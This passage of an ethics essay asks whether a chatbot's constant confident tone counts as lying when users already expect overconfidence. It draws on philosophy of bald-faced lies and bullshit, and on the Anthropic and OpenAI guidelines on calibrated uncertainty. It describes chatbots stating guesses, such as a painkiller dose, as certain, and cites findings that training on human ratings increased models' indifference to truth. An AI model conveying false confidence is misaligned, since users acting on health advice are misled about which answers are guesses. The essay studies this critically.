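This danger is smaller if the new hedges are blunt. A user who is used to plain statements will probably notice "I'm guessing, so check the leaflet", because the words mean the same whoever uses them. Someone whose old assistant put "I think" in front of everything is more likely to miss a hedge that now reflects real doubt. Both users still have to find out how well the new hedges predict mistakes.

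Users who ignore tone also give companies less reason to improve it. Academic references have a similar problem. If every professor calls every student outstanding, admissions staff learn to ignore the word. They aren't fooled, but they can't tell which students are outstanding, and a professor who honestly calls a good student "good" will damage that student's chances. Similarly, a company that made its chatbot sound sure only when it had good grounds would get little credit from users who no longer paid attention to tone. It would have to persuade them to pay attention again, perhaps by expressing confidence in a new form, such as a percentage.

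### Lies that fool nobody

Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can be dishonest without trying to deceive anyone. Their usual test cases are *bald-faced lies*, in which speaker and hearer both know that the statement is false. In an example from Thomas Carson, a student who cheated tells the dean, "I did not cheat." The student knows that the dean knows this is false, but says it because the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess.

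Carson thinks this is a lie. On his definition, liars say something they believe is false and *warrant* it, which means they assure the hearer that it is true. The student gives that assurance even though it can't convince the dean. Roy Sorensen, in *Bald-Faced Lies!* (2007), agrees that such statements are lies but doesn't think they are wrong in the way ordinary lies are, since they don't fool anyone.

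A chatbot does something similar when it is guessing and says "definitely eight tablets" to a user who knows that its "definitely" means nothing. It presents itself as certain, and the user doesn't believe it. If Carson is right, common knowledge of overconfidence wouldn't stop this from being a lie, provided that the chatbot in some sense believed it was unsure. If Sorensen is right, it could be a lie without doing any of the usual harm. Saying "eight tablets" without "definitely" is again easier to defend.

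Others deny that the student lies, because the traditional definition of lying requires an intention to deceive and he has none. Jessica Keiser argues that he is making a move in a disciplinary procedure, not taking part in a conversation. That would make his denial much like the prisoner's plea of not guilty, which Paley also excused. But a person who asks about a painkiller wants to know the answer and is not conducting a procedure.

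Jennifer Lackey gives a different reply, which counts more against the chatbot. She thinks the student is lying because he is being deceptive, and that people can be deceptive by concealing information as well as by creating false beliefs. The student withholds the confession that the dean needs, much as a chatbot with a constant tone withholds information about which of its answers are guesses. But on Lackey's account, being deceptive requires an intention to conceal, and there may be no intention behind a tone that comes from training.

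Another of Carson's cases helps to explain why a lie that deceives nobody might still be wrong. A frightened witness to a murder testifies that he saw nothing, although everyone in court has watched a video of him seeing it. He misleads nobody and may deserve sympathy, but he owed the court his evidence and didn't give it. If a chatbot owes its users an indication of doubt, it still owes them one when they expect it to be overconfident.

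### Indifference to the truth

For Harry Frankfurt, the fault lies in the speaker's attitude. In *On Bullshit*, he describes an orator who talks grandly on the Fourth of July about how God guided America's founders. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to change anyone's mind about history, and he doesn't care whether his words are true.

In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter might not deceive people about the facts or about his beliefs, but "what he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." He hides that he isn't trying to get things right. On this account, the defence from common knowledge still has some force, because a chatbot has no hidden enterprise if everyone knows that its tone has nothing to do with the grounds for what it says.

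Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT in 2024. In an abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, they argue that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They distinguish *hard* bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from *soft* bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They are sure that ChatGPT produces the soft kind but less sure about the hard kind, and in a published correction (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) they repeat that they are not confident chatbots have intentions at all.

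Users' expectations don't affect whether a claim is soft bullshit, because the term is defined by the speaker's indifference to the truth, without reference to an audience. Listeners may know about that indifference, but their knowing doesn't make the speaker more careful.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object in *Cut the Crap* (2025) that the label relies on a traditional picture of language, in which every sentence has a speaker who means something by it. A more practical objection is that chatbots aren't indifferent to the truth in what they produce. Developers reward them for correct answers during training, and a chatbot that is right four times in five is responding to something other than how a sentence sounds.

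An answer's content can depend on the truth even when its tone doesn't. A chatbot may say "six" rather than "eight" because its training data supports six, yet sound just as sure when the data supports no answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) measures indifference to truth by how weakly a model's claims correlate with the probabilities it assigns internally, and finds that training on human ratings increased this indifference. If a similar measure were applied only to tone, a chatbot that always sounded sure would score as completely indifferent, however accurate its answers were.

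### What developers ask of their chatbots

Anthropic has published a constitution describing how it wants its chatbot Claude to behave (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Model Integrity and Character* quotes a passage from the constitution which says that Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". Under the constitution, Claude should also acknowledge doubt or ignorance where relevant, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has.

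Someone defending a constant tone could claim that it satisfies the last of these rules, because a tone that conveys no confidence can't convey too much. The duty to acknowledge doubt is harder to meet this way, because a chatbot that states a guess in its usual tone hasn't acknowledged any doubt, whatever its users have come to expect. The rules also apply to underconfidence, so the Claude models that understated their confidence about charts and faces fell short too.

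The constitution comes closest to allowing the excuse where it distinguishes sincere from performative assertions. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, in which Claude puts something forward as true in its own voice, but not performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express Claude's own views, such as a persuasive essay the user asked for. Like the argument about tone, this exemption depends on shared knowledge.

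But the user with the painkiller is asking for the actual dose. Knowing that the chatbot always sounds sure doesn't make its reply a performance. If it did, the dose it gives would not be a sincere answer either, and the user would have no reason to read it.

Some personal codes of honesty are more permissive. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, allows false words when people have agreed to them, as in the board game Diplomacy, and when everybody knows that the words no longer mean anything. A defender of the constant tone could appeal to the second exception if everybody knew that the tone meant nothing.

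OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. Honesty now includes being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about", as summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also tells the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). A person about to take eight tablets would probably respond to learning that the figure was a guess.

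The version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025), had a more direct rule of thumb, which was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. Under that rule, users' low expectations don't excuse leaving out a hedge, because a user who ignores the chatbot's usual tone would still fetch the leaflet if this particular answer came with one.

OpenAI lets users switch off some of its rules. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains that each principle has a level. Users can lift "User" principles by saying so explicitly, while "Guideline" principles stop applying whenever the context clearly calls for it. In an earlier version, the rule against lying was at the User level and the one about expressing uncertainty was only a Guideline, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under rules like these, somebody practising for a pub quiz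 could ask for one-word answers and get them without hedges.

However, expecting unhedged answers is different from asking for them. A user may be resigned to a chatbot's confident tone and still want to know when it is guessing. Most people Warren and colleagues surveyed considered knowing this important for health advice. The new Spec makes a similar distinction about opinions. Users can ask the model to take a side, but it shouldn't take one merely because they seem likely to welcome it.

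So users' expectation of overconfidence would not excuse it under either company's text, though OpenAI's gives users more room to waive the hedges themselves. Both documents describe what the companies aim for. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a user who has read the Spec still can't assume that an unhedged answer is well-founded.
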